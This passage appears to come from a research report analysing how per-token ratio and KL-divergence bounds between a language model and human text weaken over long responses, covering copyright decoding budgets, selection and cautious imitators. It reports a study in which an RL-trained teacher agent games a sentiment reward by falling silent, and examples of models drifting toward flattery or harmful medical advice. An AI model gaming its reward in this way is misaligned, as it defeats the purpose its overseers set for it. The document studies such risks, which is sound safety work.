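The length at which the bound reaches 1 grows only with the logarithm of the event's rarity, so an event a million times rarer than one in a million only doubles it. A smaller c helps more, since the length is roughly proportional to 1/(c − 1) when c is close to 1. But the evidence on chat models suggests a large c. The "Marcus Chen" answers suggest c = 97, and at that value the bound for a one-in-a-million event reaches 1 after about three tokens.

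The bound also loses most of its usefulness well before it reaches 1. At c = 1.1, it rises from one in a million to 1% after 97 tokens.

### How long current responses are

Even ordinary chat replies, which are short for current systems, are too long for the bound to be informative when c = 1.1. In *FineServe* (2026), a dataset of requests to deployed models, most replies have at most 300 tokens, whatever the task. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that most outputs in its traffic have between 10 and 1,000 tokens.

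Reasoning makes responses longer. In *TRACE* (2026), reasoning traces averaged 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b and 5,199 for QwQ-32B. *RFEval* (2026) counts the reasoning and the answer together, and its highest average was 13,403 tokens, for a 7-billion-parameter model on one of seven tasks.

Agents, which call a model repeatedly and let it use tools, generate the most text. Each step is usually short. *TraceLab* (2026) found a median of 252 tokens per step for Claude and 184 for Codex, with about eight steps in a full response. But Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* that most of the agents they ran averaged 12 to 62 turns per task, and one, in a configuration that tended to repeat failed edits, took 786. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), agents worked for up to an hour at a time. Those running on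 Claude Opus 4.7 generated 22,800 tokens per session on the benchmark where they wrote least, and those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 155,600 on the one where they wrote most.

For each length, there is a largest c at which the bound for a one-in-a-million event stays below 1:

| Output | Tokens | c must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | 300 | 1.047 |
| Long chat reply | 1,000 | 1.014 |
| Reasoning trace, QwQ-32B | 5,199 | 1.0027 |
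| Reasoning and answer, highest average | 13,403 | 1.0010 |
| Agent session, Opus 4.7 | 22,800 | 1.0006 |
| Agent session, Sonnet 4.6 | 155,600 | 1.00009 |

At c = 1.00009, the model could assign a probability of at most 50.0045% to a token that 50% of people would write. Nobody could verify a limit this tight from human samples, and temperature or truncation alone would break it.

T counts only the tokens the model generates. Yuan and colleagues measured average contexts of 69,000 to 80,000 tokens on a set of software engineering tasks, but these include prompts and tool results. If a tool would return the same results to a person who gave the same commands, those results cancel in the ratio, as the robot's surroundings did in SPoRt.

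Hidden reasoning is harder to classify because people don't write down a reasoning trace before they answer, so the human reference may not include one. A developer could instead assume the ratio bound only for the visible reply, after averaging over all the reasoning that might precede it. T would then be a few hundred tokens instead of several thousand, but the c for those averaged probabilities would need separate evidence.

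### A coin that reaches the event

A vacuous bound could in principle come from a wasteful proof, with a better proof still to find. Coin flips show that it doesn't. Let human text be a series of fair coin flips, and let the model write heads with a probability of 0.6 and tails with 0.4. The per-token ratio is 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, so the ratio bound holds with c = 1.2 in every context. Now let E be the event that at least 55% of the flips are heads:

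| Flips | Probability of E for people | Probability of E for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | almost exactly 1 |

For 1,000 flips, the event bound is around 10⁷⁶, far above the maximum possible probability of 1. Even a better proof could lower the limit only to 0.999 at best, because this model satisfies the assumption and reaches that value.

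Over the same range of lengths, E becomes extremely rare for people and nearly certain for the model. People average 50% heads and the model averages 60%. Each stays closer to its own average as the series gets longer, so a threshold of 55% eventually separates them almost perfectly.

Flattery can build up in the same way. If a model picks the more flattering of two acceptable words slightly too often, no single word looks odd and every probability ratio stays small. After a thousand such choices, nearly every reply could be more flattering than almost anything a person would write. If that much flattery is harmful, a per-token limit of 1.2 doesn't prevent the harm.

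### Human text conditioned on the event

The coin has a simple structure, but a more general construction works for ordinary text. Collect all the responses that people might write to a prompt, discard every response outside E, and let the model draw from what is left in proportion to the human probabilities. This model produces E every time. By Bayes' rule, its per-token ratio is

p(token | text so far) / h(token | text so far) = h(E | text so far plus the token) / h(E | text so far)

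So a token's ratio is the factor by which the token multiplies the human probability that the response will end up in E. The ratio is 1 if the token leaves that probability unchanged and below 1 if the token lowers it. The construction obeys the ratio bound as long as no single token multiplies the probability by more than c.

The ratios along a response in E multiply to 1/h(E), since the human probability of E starts at h(E) and ends at 1. For a one-in-a-million event, the product is a million, which twenty tokens can reach if each doubles the probability. If the probability rises evenly over 1,000 tokens, each token raises it by only 1.4%. These numbers match the table of thresholds because a gradual rise reduces the surprisal of E at exactly the rate that c allows.

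Suppose one reply in a million tells the user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A reply might open with sympathy about side effects, continue with stories of patients who felt better without the drug, and then complain about doctors who prescribe too much. People write sentences like these, and each one makes the final advice a little more likely. Perhaps 10% of people who had written all of them would add the advice. A model can take each of these steps slightly more often than people do.

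In the last step, a single word such as "stop" may raise the probability of the advice from 10% to 100%. A model that always wrote that word would have a ratio of 10 there, which breaks a limit of c = 2. But a model could follow the construction up to that word and then write it with a probability of 20%, the most that c = 2 permits. It would then give the advice in a fifth of its replies, 200,000 times as often as people do.

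Such a model can arise unintentionally. If raters give every reply in E one point more than any other reply, and the KL penalty in reinforcement learning is weak, the model that maximizes the training objective is close to the base model conditioned on E. Raters who prefer flattering answers, for example, could push a model in this direction.

A model with a vacuous bound isn't necessarily harmful. One of the two SPoRt policies stayed safe long after its bound had passed 1, though only test runs could show this.

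### Events that come without warning

For some events, the c^T factor is far too pessimistic. Suppose people type "teh" for "the" once in 10,000 tokens on average, and nothing in the preceding text makes this typo more or less likely. A model with c = 2 then makes it at most twice in 10,000 tokens on average. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one such typo is 9.5% for people and at most 18.1% for the model. The model can't raise the risk further by steering towards contexts where people make the typo more often, because there are none.

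This works because the ratio assumption covers every context, so the count of tokens can start anywhere in a response. Given the text so far, the probability that the next w tokens are harmful is at most c^w times the human probability given the same text. If people would write the harmful w-token passage next with a probability of at most δ after any text whatsoever, then adding up over the starting points in a response of T tokens gives

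probability of the passage anywhere in the response ≤ T · c^w · δ

This bound grows in proportion to T, not exponentially. With c = 2, w = 10 and δ = one in a billion, it is about 0.1% at T = 1,000, while the event bound exceeds 100% long before then.

The condition on δ is hard to meet, though, because it must hold even in contexts where harm is common. People rarely insult a stranger in a reply about train times, but they often do at the end of an angry rant, and a model can create that context by writing the rant itself. Most harms that worry developers depend on context in this way, so δ can't be small for them.

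### Exact copying

Exact reproduction of a long text is the most favourable case for a per-token limit, because the event's own surprisal grows with length. Let s be the average surprisal per token of some fixed text under the reference. The reference then produces the first T tokens of that text with probability e^(−sT), and the event bound becomes

p(copy of T tokens) ≤ c^T · e^(−sT) = e^((log c − s) · T)

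The bound's usefulness now depends only on how log c compares with s. If log c is smaller, the bound shrinks exponentially with length, so longer copies get better protection, but the bound is vacuous at every length when log c is larger.

Vijayavallabh measured s for 758 passages from 16 copyrighted novels, using a small model trained only on openly licensed text as the reference. The median was 3.197 nats per token, which is above log c for any c up to about 24. At c = 2, the probability of copying a 64-token passage with the median surprisal of 204.8 nats would be at most about 10⁻⁷⁰. But for a reply of the same length, c = 2 puts no useful limit on the probability of a harm that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference.

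The guarantee for copying also survives in longer responses. The count can start where the copy starts, and even the true preceding text from the novel leaves the continuation very improbable under the reference. Multiplying 10⁻⁷⁰ by a thousand possible starting points changes little. (Prompts that contain the passage remain an exception.)

The bound can still be informative about harmful content in long responses, even though any particular long text is improbable. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) proves that the average surprisal per token of a long text, under the model that generated it, approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. If that entropy averages 2 nats, a typical 500-token text has a surprisal of about 1,000 nats, whether it explains how to bake bread or how to poison someone. But many different texts usually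 count as the same harm. If one person in a million would explain the poisoning, each in different words, each explanation could have a surprisal of 1,000 nats, while the event that someone explains it has a surprisal of only 13.8. The event bound depends on the surprisal of the event, which may not grow with length at all if the harm is defined by its content. For an event such as "contains at least one insult", surprisal even falls with length, because longer human texts are more likely to contain an insult.

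Vyas and colleagues give a token-level version of the argument about copying. They trained two language models on separate halves of a web corpus, so a work that appeared in only one half was unknown to the other model. At each step they took the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each possible token and rescaled the results, which limits how far the combined model's probabilities can exceed those of either model. For models with 350 million parameters, the resulting limit on max-divergence averaged 0.228 bits per token, about 7% of the average entropy of 3.225 bits. For models with 125 million parameters, the limit averaged 0.508 bits per token, and the average entropy was 3.637 bits.

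If both averages held at every token, the probability of copying a string of n tokens would be at most about 2^(−3n), or 2^(−150) for 50 tokens. Vyas and colleagues assume for this calculation that the allowance stays near its average and that surprisals under the safe model stay within a constant factor of their average. They say these assumptions won't strictly hold. Formulaic text is one likely exception, because each next word may have a surprisal close to zero.

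The paper's figures would not help much against other harms. An average allowance of 0.228 bits per token corresponds to a ratio of about 1.17, which is small compared with any plausible ratio between a chat model's probabilities and those of human text. Even at that ratio, the bound for a one-in-a-million event, which has a surprisal of 19.9 bits, would reach 1 after 87 tokens.

### Per-token copyright budgets

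Developers can also impose a per-token limit with software, and the method that *Anchored Decoding* describes does so for copyright. It runs two models side by side: a safe model, called the anchor, trained on openly licensed text, and a stronger "risky" model that may have memorised protected works. At each token it mixes their distributions by the rule

p(token) ∝ safe(token)^(1−w) · risky(token)^w

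where w is between 0 and 1. The software picks the largest w for which the KL divergence of the mixture from the anchor fits an allowance. The user sets an average allowance of k nats per token, so a response of up to T_max tokens has a total budget K = k · T_max.

Unspent allowance carries over to later tokens. Vijayavallabh found that imitating the risky model on ordinary text uses about 0.86 nats per token. At that rate, a response uses 43 nats on its first 50 tokens, so at k = 3 it could use up to 110 nats on the next one. The software starts with a deduction, which is larger when the prompt looks like text that the risky model has memorised. Carrying allowance over improves quality because the software can use more of it where the two models disagree. But a short copied passage may also draw on the budget of the whole response, so we can't bound the passage by counting only from where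 it starts, as we could with a fixed ratio limit at every token.

Vijayavallabh's Proposition 1 shows that such a budget, set at K nats for the whole response, allows an event to have probability 1 if and only if K is at least the event's surprisal under the anchor. This holds for every order of Rényi divergence from KL to max-divergence.

The order makes no difference because conditioning the anchor on E multiplies the probability of every response in E by the same factor, e^S. The log ratio is then S for every response the conditioned model can produce, so its average and its maximum are both S. A budget of S is therefore enough for a model that always produces E, and Vijayavallabh shows that no model can do so with a smaller budget. He notes that the identity was already known and that his contribution is to apply it to the budgets of actual systems.

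For a response limit of 200 tokens, the threshold comes out as follows for different amounts of protected text:

| Protected text | Median surprisal under the anchor (nats) | Bound reaches 1 at k (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 32.0 | 0.16 |
| 20 tokens | 63.9 | 0.32 |
| 50 tokens | 159.8 | 0.80 |
| 64 tokens (a whole passage) | 204.8 | 1.02 |
| 100 tokens | 319.7 | 1.60 |

According to Vijayavallabh, the developers of anchored decoding set k = 3. Over 200 tokens that allows 600 nats, nearly four times the median surprisal of a 50-token window. It also exceeds the surprisal of all 758 passages, so the guarantee rules out copying none of them. On ordinary prompts the software used only 165 nats on average, but a guarantee has to account for the full amount allowed.

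In practice the method suppresses copying far better than it guarantees. *Anchored Decoding* reports that the method closes up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the risky model and the anchor. Vijayavallabh tested it with risky models he had deliberately trained to memorise the passages. In nine pairings of an anchor with such a model, copying did not reach 1% of the protected words until k was 0.88 to 1.17 times the anchor's surprisal per token, depending on the pairing. The guarantee for a 50-token window stopped ruling out any copying much earlier, at 0.08 to 0.17 times that surprisal, so over a wide range of settings the tests found almost no copying even though the guarantee allowed it. But the tests cover only the works and prompts he tried, and a guarantee is meant to cover the others.

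These measurements come from a single-author preprint, and the author has already corrected a different theorem in an earlier draft. The threshold is easier to trust because its proof is short and readers can check it.

The budget also differs from a ratio bound because anchored decoding limits the KL divergence at each token, so individual tokens can have ratios much larger than e^k. A ratio bound with c = 20 would correspond to a limit of 3 nats on the max-divergence at each token. Both kinds of budget become vacuous at the same total, but below it the KL budget is much weaker. At k = 0.5, a 200-token response has a budget of 100 nats, less than the 159.8 nats of the median 50-token window. A 100-nat limit on max-divergence would hold the probability of that window to at most about e^(−60), while the same limit on KL divergence would allow it to be as high as 0.63.

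## Do average measures of closeness hold up better over long responses?

The event bound raises c, the worst ratio in any context, to the power of the response's length. Most tokens in a typical response have ratios close to 1, so KL divergence, which averages over tokens, grows more slowly. It still grows with length, though, and a small KL divergence rules out much less than a small maximum ratio does.

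### Adding up KL divergence over tokens

The KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token:

D(p‖h) = average of (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T)

Here D_t is the KL divergence of the model's next-token distribution from the human one after the first t − 1 tokens, averaged over responses drawn from the model. The rule holds because the log of the sequence ratio is the sum of the logs of the per-token ratios. For the divergence in the other direction, p and h swap places and the average is over human responses.

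If the divergence averages d nats per token, the total divergence over a response of T tokens is d · T. This total can't exceed T · log c, and it may be far smaller. Suppose a model's ratio reaches 100 in a few rare contexts, but its divergence averages 0.01 nats per token. Over 300 tokens, the total is 3 nats, while the event bound allows for 300 · ln 100, or about 1,382 nats.

However, as with copyright budgets, a KL divergence of 3 nats allows much larger departures from the reference than a max-divergence of 3 nats. Vijayavallabh shows that if the total KL divergence is K and an event has surprisal S under the reference, the event's probability under the model can be as high as about K/S. A model reaches this limit by producing the event in that share of its replies and writing exactly as people do in the rest.

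The divergence from human to model, which training reduces, permits even more. With a total of K in that direction, a model can give a probability of 1 − e^(−K) to an event that people never produce. For an event that people produce once in a million replies, and a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the limits are:

| Response length | Total K (nats) | Highest probability, K from model to human | Highest probability, K from human to model |
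|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 500 | 5 | 41% | 99.3% |
| 1,382 | 13.8 | 100% | almost 100% |

Even after one token, the event can be 1,600 times as frequent as among people.

An average of 0.01 nats would also be hard to achieve. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small chat models on human answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, the median divergence from human to model was between 0.29 and 8.2 nats per question, depending on the model and survey. Afterwards it was between 0.012 and 0.045. Prose is much harder to imitate than a choice among a few listed answers, but even if every token of a reply had a divergence in that range, the total would reach 1 nat after roughly 20 to 85 tokens.

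Skobelev and colleagues study mode collapse, in which a model's responses to a prompt resemble one another more than human responses do. They measure it by the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are the same. They prove that the model's collision probability differs from the human one by at most the square root of the total KL divergence from human to model. If responses average T tokens and the divergence averages d nats per token, this bound is √(T · d). Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1 anyway, so the bound is informative only while the total divergence is below 1 nat. At 0.01 nats per token, that means responses averaging fewer than 100 tokens.

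The paper's appendix calls the relative version of this bound "usually vacuous" for whole responses, because it divides the difference by the human collision probability. If two people would write the same reply one time in a million, a total of 0.01 nats allows a difference of 0.1, which is 100,000 times that probability.

The models matched people much more closely on single-step survey answers. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio of model to human collision probability was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey.

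### When the log ratio stays near its mean

A model reaches the K/S limit by having a log ratio near zero in most replies and a huge one in a few. If the log ratio of a whole response is nearly always close to its mean, the event bound returns in a better form. Vyas and colleagues prove this for their copyright setting, and the same proof works with a human reference. Let K be the mean log ratio over the model's responses, which is the total KL divergence. If the log ratio differs from K by more than a fraction r of K with probability at most δ, then

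p(E | x) ≤ e^((1+r)K) · h(E | x) + δ

The proof divides the responses in E into two groups. Those with a log ratio of at most (1+r)K are at most e^((1+r)K) times as probable under the model as under the human reference, so adding up their probabilities gives the first term. The remaining responses have a total probability of at most δ.

For the model that writes heads 60% of the time, the log ratio is at most 0.182 nats per flip but averages only 0.020. Over 1,000 flips, the total averages 20 nats and exceeds 40 in fewer than one in a thousand series. The event bound can therefore use an exponent of 40 instead of 182, provided 0.001 is added to the bound.

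The exponent still grows in proportion to length. For a one-in-a-million event, the bound reaches 1 after about 690 flips at best, compared with 76 for the original bound.

Coin flips stay close to their average because they are independent. In a chat reply, the first few tokens can determine much of what follows. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request half the time, using a fixed sentence with a log ratio of 7 nats, and otherwise writes a long answer with a log ratio of about 60. The mean is 33.5, but no reply is near it. The bound then needs an exponent of 60 to cover the long answers. (A model that always refuses in the same words causes no such problem, since its log ratio never varies.)

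Rare templates are a bigger problem for average measures. Suppose 1% of the replies to a prompt are a stock harmful passage with a log ratio of 200 nats, and the rest have a log ratio of 5, so the mean is only about 7. A developer can raise the exponent to 200, which makes the bound vacuous for almost any harm, or leave the passage out and accept a δ of 1%, but the bound permits the harmful passage either way.

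The bound also can't go below δ, however rare the harm is among people. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one reply in a million, a developer would need a δ below one in a million. Estimating a δ that small by sampling would take about three million model replies, each with a known human probability. Nobody knows the human probability of even one long reply.

### What a small total permits

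Suppose instead that the total divergence of a model from its reference is at most K, however long the response is. By the chain rule, each position with a divergence above ε adds more than ε to the total, so there can be at most K/ε such positions on average. Vijayavallabh states this as a limit on copyright budgets, but the argument works for any reference.

If K = 10 nats and ε = 0.5 nats, a 1,000-token response has, on average, at most 20 positions where the divergence exceeds 0.5 nats. The model stays close to the reference at the rest. This resembles the finding that post-training changes next-token probabilities at relatively few positions.

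But a few positions can determine the whole response. Suppose the model always starts with the same three tokens, each of which people choose 3.6% of the time given the ones before. About one person in 21,000 would start this way. Each token adds 3.3 nats to the divergence, so the three together account for the full total of about 10 nats. For the other 997 tokens, the model's probabilities can exactly match those of people who started the same way, adding nothing to the divergence. If the three tokens begin an angry rant, every response will be a rant, even though the divergence averages only 0.01 nats per token.

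The limit of 20 is also an average over replies, so a model could match the reference completely in nine of ten replies and deviate at 200 positions in the tenth.

A fixed total also allows few useful changes. Vijayavallabh measured a rate of 0.86 nats per token for imitating a stronger model, which would use up a total of 10 nats in about 12 tokens. He concludes that a per-token method must either let its total grow with the length of the response or follow the reference at almost every token.

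### What training controls at any length

Two theoretical results avoid a penalty for length. The first concerns the coverage profile, which is the share of human responses that are at least N times as probable in the data as under the model. If the total divergence from human to model is K, this share is at most K / (ln N − 1). For K = 10 and N = 1,000, that limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out. Chen and colleagues therefore analyse the training itself. They prove that if training selects, from some class of models, the one that gives the training text the highest probability, the coverage profile improves with more data at a rate that doesn't depend directly on length, and improves even faster for larger N.

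In a graph reasoning task, models were trained on sequences of three different lengths. The trained models' KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but their coverage profile was about the same at all three lengths.

The coin whose rare side never comes up in the training data explains the difference. The best-fitting model gives that side zero probability, so its KL divergence is infinite. But if the rare side comes up once in 1,000 flips, the model badly underestimates the probability of the result on only one flip in 1,000.

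The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly and that training finds the best-fitting model. Chen and colleagues find that a dependence on length returns when they analyse stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, in a simplified class of models. Rescaling the size of each training step removes this dependence.

Coverage uses the ratio of human probability to model probability, while safety arguments depend on the reverse. Suppose a model writes as people do in a tenth of its replies, and the other nine tenths are text that no person would write. The model gives every human response a tenth of the probability that people give it, so the coverage profile is zero for any N above 10, which is a perfect score. The measure suits Chen and colleagues' purpose of drawing N responses and keeping the best, but a chat service that shows users the first response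 it draws can't discard the bad ones.

The other result, a theorem by Cao and Vempala, is about tests that look at k tokens at a time. It does cover text that a model overproduces, and the model size it requires doesn't depend on the length of the document.

If a test can recognise the model's text, the proof improves the model by making the continuations the test flags less probable, which lowers the training loss. So if a slightly larger model barely lowers the loss, no test of the given size can succeed. The model's size grows only polynomially with k, but the bound on its running time grows at least exponentially.

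A simpler inequality in the same paper also depends on the length of the window instead of the whole response. If the divergence from human to model averages d nats per token, no test that reads a window of k tokens has an advantage above √(k · d / 2). For this bound to guarantee an advantage of at most 1% on 50-token windows, d must be at most 0.000004 nats.

Both the theorem and the inequality average over contexts from the training text, but in a long response, most tokens follow text that the model wrote. A model could continue human text almost perfectly and still write something harmful after several hundred tokens of its own, if those tokens lead to a context that is rare in the training data.

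### Why closeness to an imitator isn't enough

The usual penalty in reinforcement learning keeps a model close to a base model that imitates people, not to the people themselves. As the first section explained, an imitator can fit human behaviour very well and still have an infinite KL divergence from it. Cohen and colleagues point out that the final model can therefore be very close to the imitator and infinitely far from people.

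They then prove that this gap can allow extreme behaviour in an idealised Bayesian imitator. The imitator gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, and more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and from then on predicts actions that maximise reward. If it takes 20 extra bits to describe the event, the reward and the switch, the second hypothesis has 2^(−20), or about a millionth, of the first one's weight.

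Training data can't reduce that fraction, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until the event happens. So after the event, the imitator gives reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million, even if no person would behave that way. Reinforcement learning can then make this behaviour certain with a total divergence from the imitator of 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, no matter how long the behaviour continues. This divergence is the surprisal of an event, as it was for the model conditioned on E.

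More training data helps very little. It covers more events, so the simplest event that has yet to happen takes longer to describe. But the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the reward-maximising actions become more probable, even if the reference is the trusted person rather than an imitator.

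They also tested the idea on a real language model. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B played a student, and an agent built on the same model played a teacher. The agent earned a reward when a second program rated the student's replies as having positive sentiment. Its total KL divergence from the base model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token transcript, an average of at most 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token.

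With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a reliable way to get reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent afterwards added very little. With 10 nats, the teacher went silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of pairs and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%.

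If the teacher kept answering with silence in one human conversation out of 22,000, a policy that always did so would be 10 nats from human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that such conversations are even that common in the training data, so they infer that the agents were probably further from people than from the base model.

They also lengthened the conversations while keeping the total divergence fixed, which lowered the average per token. Silent turns became more frequent for the 20-nat agents and stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat ones. Judged by the per-token average, the longer conversations would have looked closer to normal.

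The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, silence is a mild failure, and the test doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple to describe. It does show that reinforcement learning can move a model permanently into a simple pattern with only a small total divergence, even though that pattern was probably rare in the model's human data.

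### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

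Suppose two hypotheses about a doctor remain:

| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise rest | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Order tests | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Operate | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask the doctor | – | – | 0.2 |

If the true description of the doctor is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more than its human probability, so the one-sided assumption holds with c = 1. Having c = 1 normally requires an exact copy, but here the probabilities of acting add up to less than 1. Since 1^T is 1 for every T, the event bound doesn't depend on length. The chance that the imitator produces a harmful response without asking for help is at most the human probability of that response.

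The guarantee extends to reinforcement learning. If a policy's total KL divergence from this imitator is at most K, its divergence from the person is also at most K, which avoids the problem with ordinary imitators. The policy must also be able to stop and ask, because there may be no action with nonzero probability under every hypothesis.

The drawback is that a person must be available to answer questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step has a finite expected value, even over unlimited time. Questions therefore become rarer, but they may never stop. For example, the probability of asking at step t could fall as 1/√t, giving about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

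The proven limit on that sum is

A · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of possible actions and w is the weight the imitator initially gives to the true hypothesis. The cut-off α determines which hypotheses stay in the set: each must have at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the more plausible ones. The true hypothesis always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, so a 99% guarantee requires α = w/100. With only two actions and w = 0.01, the limit is then about 5 × 10¹⁵. No probability exceeds 1, so the theorem says nothing about how often the imitator asks during the first 5 × 10¹⁵ steps.

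In a small simulation, the imitator needed far fewer questions. It learned to pick restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, starting from about half a million hypotheses. It asked an average of 487 questions over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation. The simulated clients would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none quit in 20 runs.

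Events in which the imitator asks for help need a separate bound, because whether it asks depends on what has happened so far. If it currently asks with probability θ, the imitator and the person together choose each action with at most 1 + θ times its human probability, and this factor approaches 1 as questions become rarer. The proven limit on the total KL divergence from the person over t steps grows as t^(2/3), so for a period 1,000 times as long, the limit on the total is 100 times as high and the limit on the average per step falls to a tenth.

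The total still grows without limit, and the resulting bound on the probability of harmful events is weak. It approaches zero very slowly as the event becomes rarer among people. With the same two actions and w = 0.01, the bound for 1,000 steps falls below 1 only when the event's human surprisal exceeds about 17 million nats, while a one-in-a-million event has a surprisal of 13.8 nats.

All these guarantees assume that the true description of the person is among the imitator's hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. Choosing α requires an estimate of w, and they have no general method for making one. The KL and event bounds also assume that the person and the surroundings respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the person chose it.

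Cohen and colleagues know of no leading language model trained as this kind of imitator, and they call a tractable approximation an open problem. An ensemble of models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. If every model in the ensemble overestimates the probability of the same rare action, the minimum of their probabilities is also too high.

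## Can a limit on the whole response replace a limit on each token?

The factor c^T arises because a model can depart from the reference at every token. A system that departs from the reference only once per response doesn't have the exponent T. The simplest such system draws several complete responses from a trusted reference and shows the user one of them.

### The selection bound

Let r(y) be the probability that the reference writes the complete response y. The system draws n responses independently from r and serves one of them, by any rule. Vijayavallabh calls this selection. The rule could be a scoring model, a majority vote or a person who wants the worst response available. In every case, the system can only serve y if at least one of the n draws was y. Each draw is y with probability r(y), so the chance that at least one of them is y can't exceed n times that:

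p(y) ≤ n · r(y)

Adding up over all the responses in an event E gives

p(E) ≤ n · r(E)

The number of tokens doesn't appear in either formula. If the reference produces E once in a million responses, selection with n = 64 produces it at most 64 times in a million. A per-token limit over 500 tokens gives very different results:

| Limit | Factor over 500 tokens | Bound for a one-in-a-million event |
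|---|---|---|
| One choice among 64 responses | 64 | 0.0064% |
| c = 1.01 at every token | 145 | 0.014% |
| c = 1.1 at every token | 5 × 10²⁰ | vacuous |
| c = 2 at every token | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | vacuous |

To match selection at this length, c would have to be about 1.008.

The factor n can't be lowered without restricting the rule that chooses among the n samples. Suppose n is 64 and each independent sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being in E. A rule that picks a response in E whenever one appears will then return one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁶⁴, or about 63.998 in a million, which is almost 64 times the chance for a single sample.

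The bound covers one response at a time. If a user sends m requests, the chance that at least one reply falls in E is at most m · n · r(E), which grows only linearly with m. But if the harm is spread over several replies, such as a recipe that the user extracts one step at a time, the factor is n^m. With n = 64, the bound for a conversation with a one-in-a-million chance under r exceeds 1 at the fourth reply, so it no longer limits anything. Reaching the bound would take a scoring rule that steers towards the harm, so Vijayavallabh recommends a scorer that neither contains the protected text nor takes instructions from the user. Without such a scorer, he recommends capping the number of requests. For a 50-token copyrighted passage, the cap would be 38 requests for all users together, since users can pool their replies.

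### Quantilizers for responses and for tokens

A quantilizer that ranks whole responses and picks a random one from the top fraction q makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference, whatever its length. A system can approximate a quantilizer with q = 1/64 by drawing 6,400 responses from the reference and serving a random one of the best 100. It serves any particular draw with probability at most 1/100, so no response becomes more than 6,400/100 = 64 times as likely as under the reference. Drawing 64 responses and serving the best has the same limit and takes a hundredth of the draws, but its choice ranks a little lower, on average at the top 1.5% of the reference's responses, compared with the top 0.8% for the exact quantilizer.

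A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of tokens at every step has a factor of (1/q)^T over a response of T tokens. With q = 0.5, the factor passes a million after 20 tokens. Very few responses contain only words from the more flattering half of the options at each step, even though half of all responses are more flattering than the median response.

Carey avoids this exponent in his games by treating a complete way of playing as one action, which keeps the factor at 1/q. He had only recordings of human play, not the distribution behind them, so he had to train networks to imitate the best recordings. Selection doesn't need this step because it returns one of the draws unchanged, but it needs fresh draws for every prompt.

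### Choosing block by block

A system can also work between these two cases by writing a response in blocks. It draws n versions of the next block, keeps one and continues from there. Each block contributes a factor of n, so a response of B blocks has a factor of n^B. For 500 tokens in ten blocks, two draws per block give a factor of 1,024. Four draws per block give a factor of about a million, which is too large to put any limit on a one-in-a-million event.

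Choosing more often can improve the text. In Vijayavallabh's tests, choosing among 64 versions of every ten tokens produced better-rated responses than choosing once among 64 complete responses. But over 200 tokens, the repeated choices can multiply a response's probability by up to 64²⁰. When he limited both methods to a total factor of 64, the single choice did better.

Like any limit on whole responses, selection within a block gives no limit on what follows a particular word in that block. Vijayavallabh shows this with a counterexample that a reviewer sent him after an earlier draft claimed such a limit. In concrete terms, suppose a block has two words, the system draws two versions, and the rule prefers "Listen idiot" to "Of course" and "Of course" to "Listen carefully":

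| Block | Reference | Selection from two draws |
|---|---|---|
| Of course | 99.9999% | almost 100% |
| Listen carefully | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a trillion |
| Listen idiot | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion |

The insult becomes only twice as likely, which is within the bound. But the system serves "Listen carefully" only when both draws are "Listen carefully", so that reply nearly disappears. After "Listen", the next word is "idiot" one time in 1,000 under the reference and 99.95% of the time under selection. The per-token ratio is therefore about 1,000 even though n is 2, and other choices of the probabilities can make it arbitrarily large.

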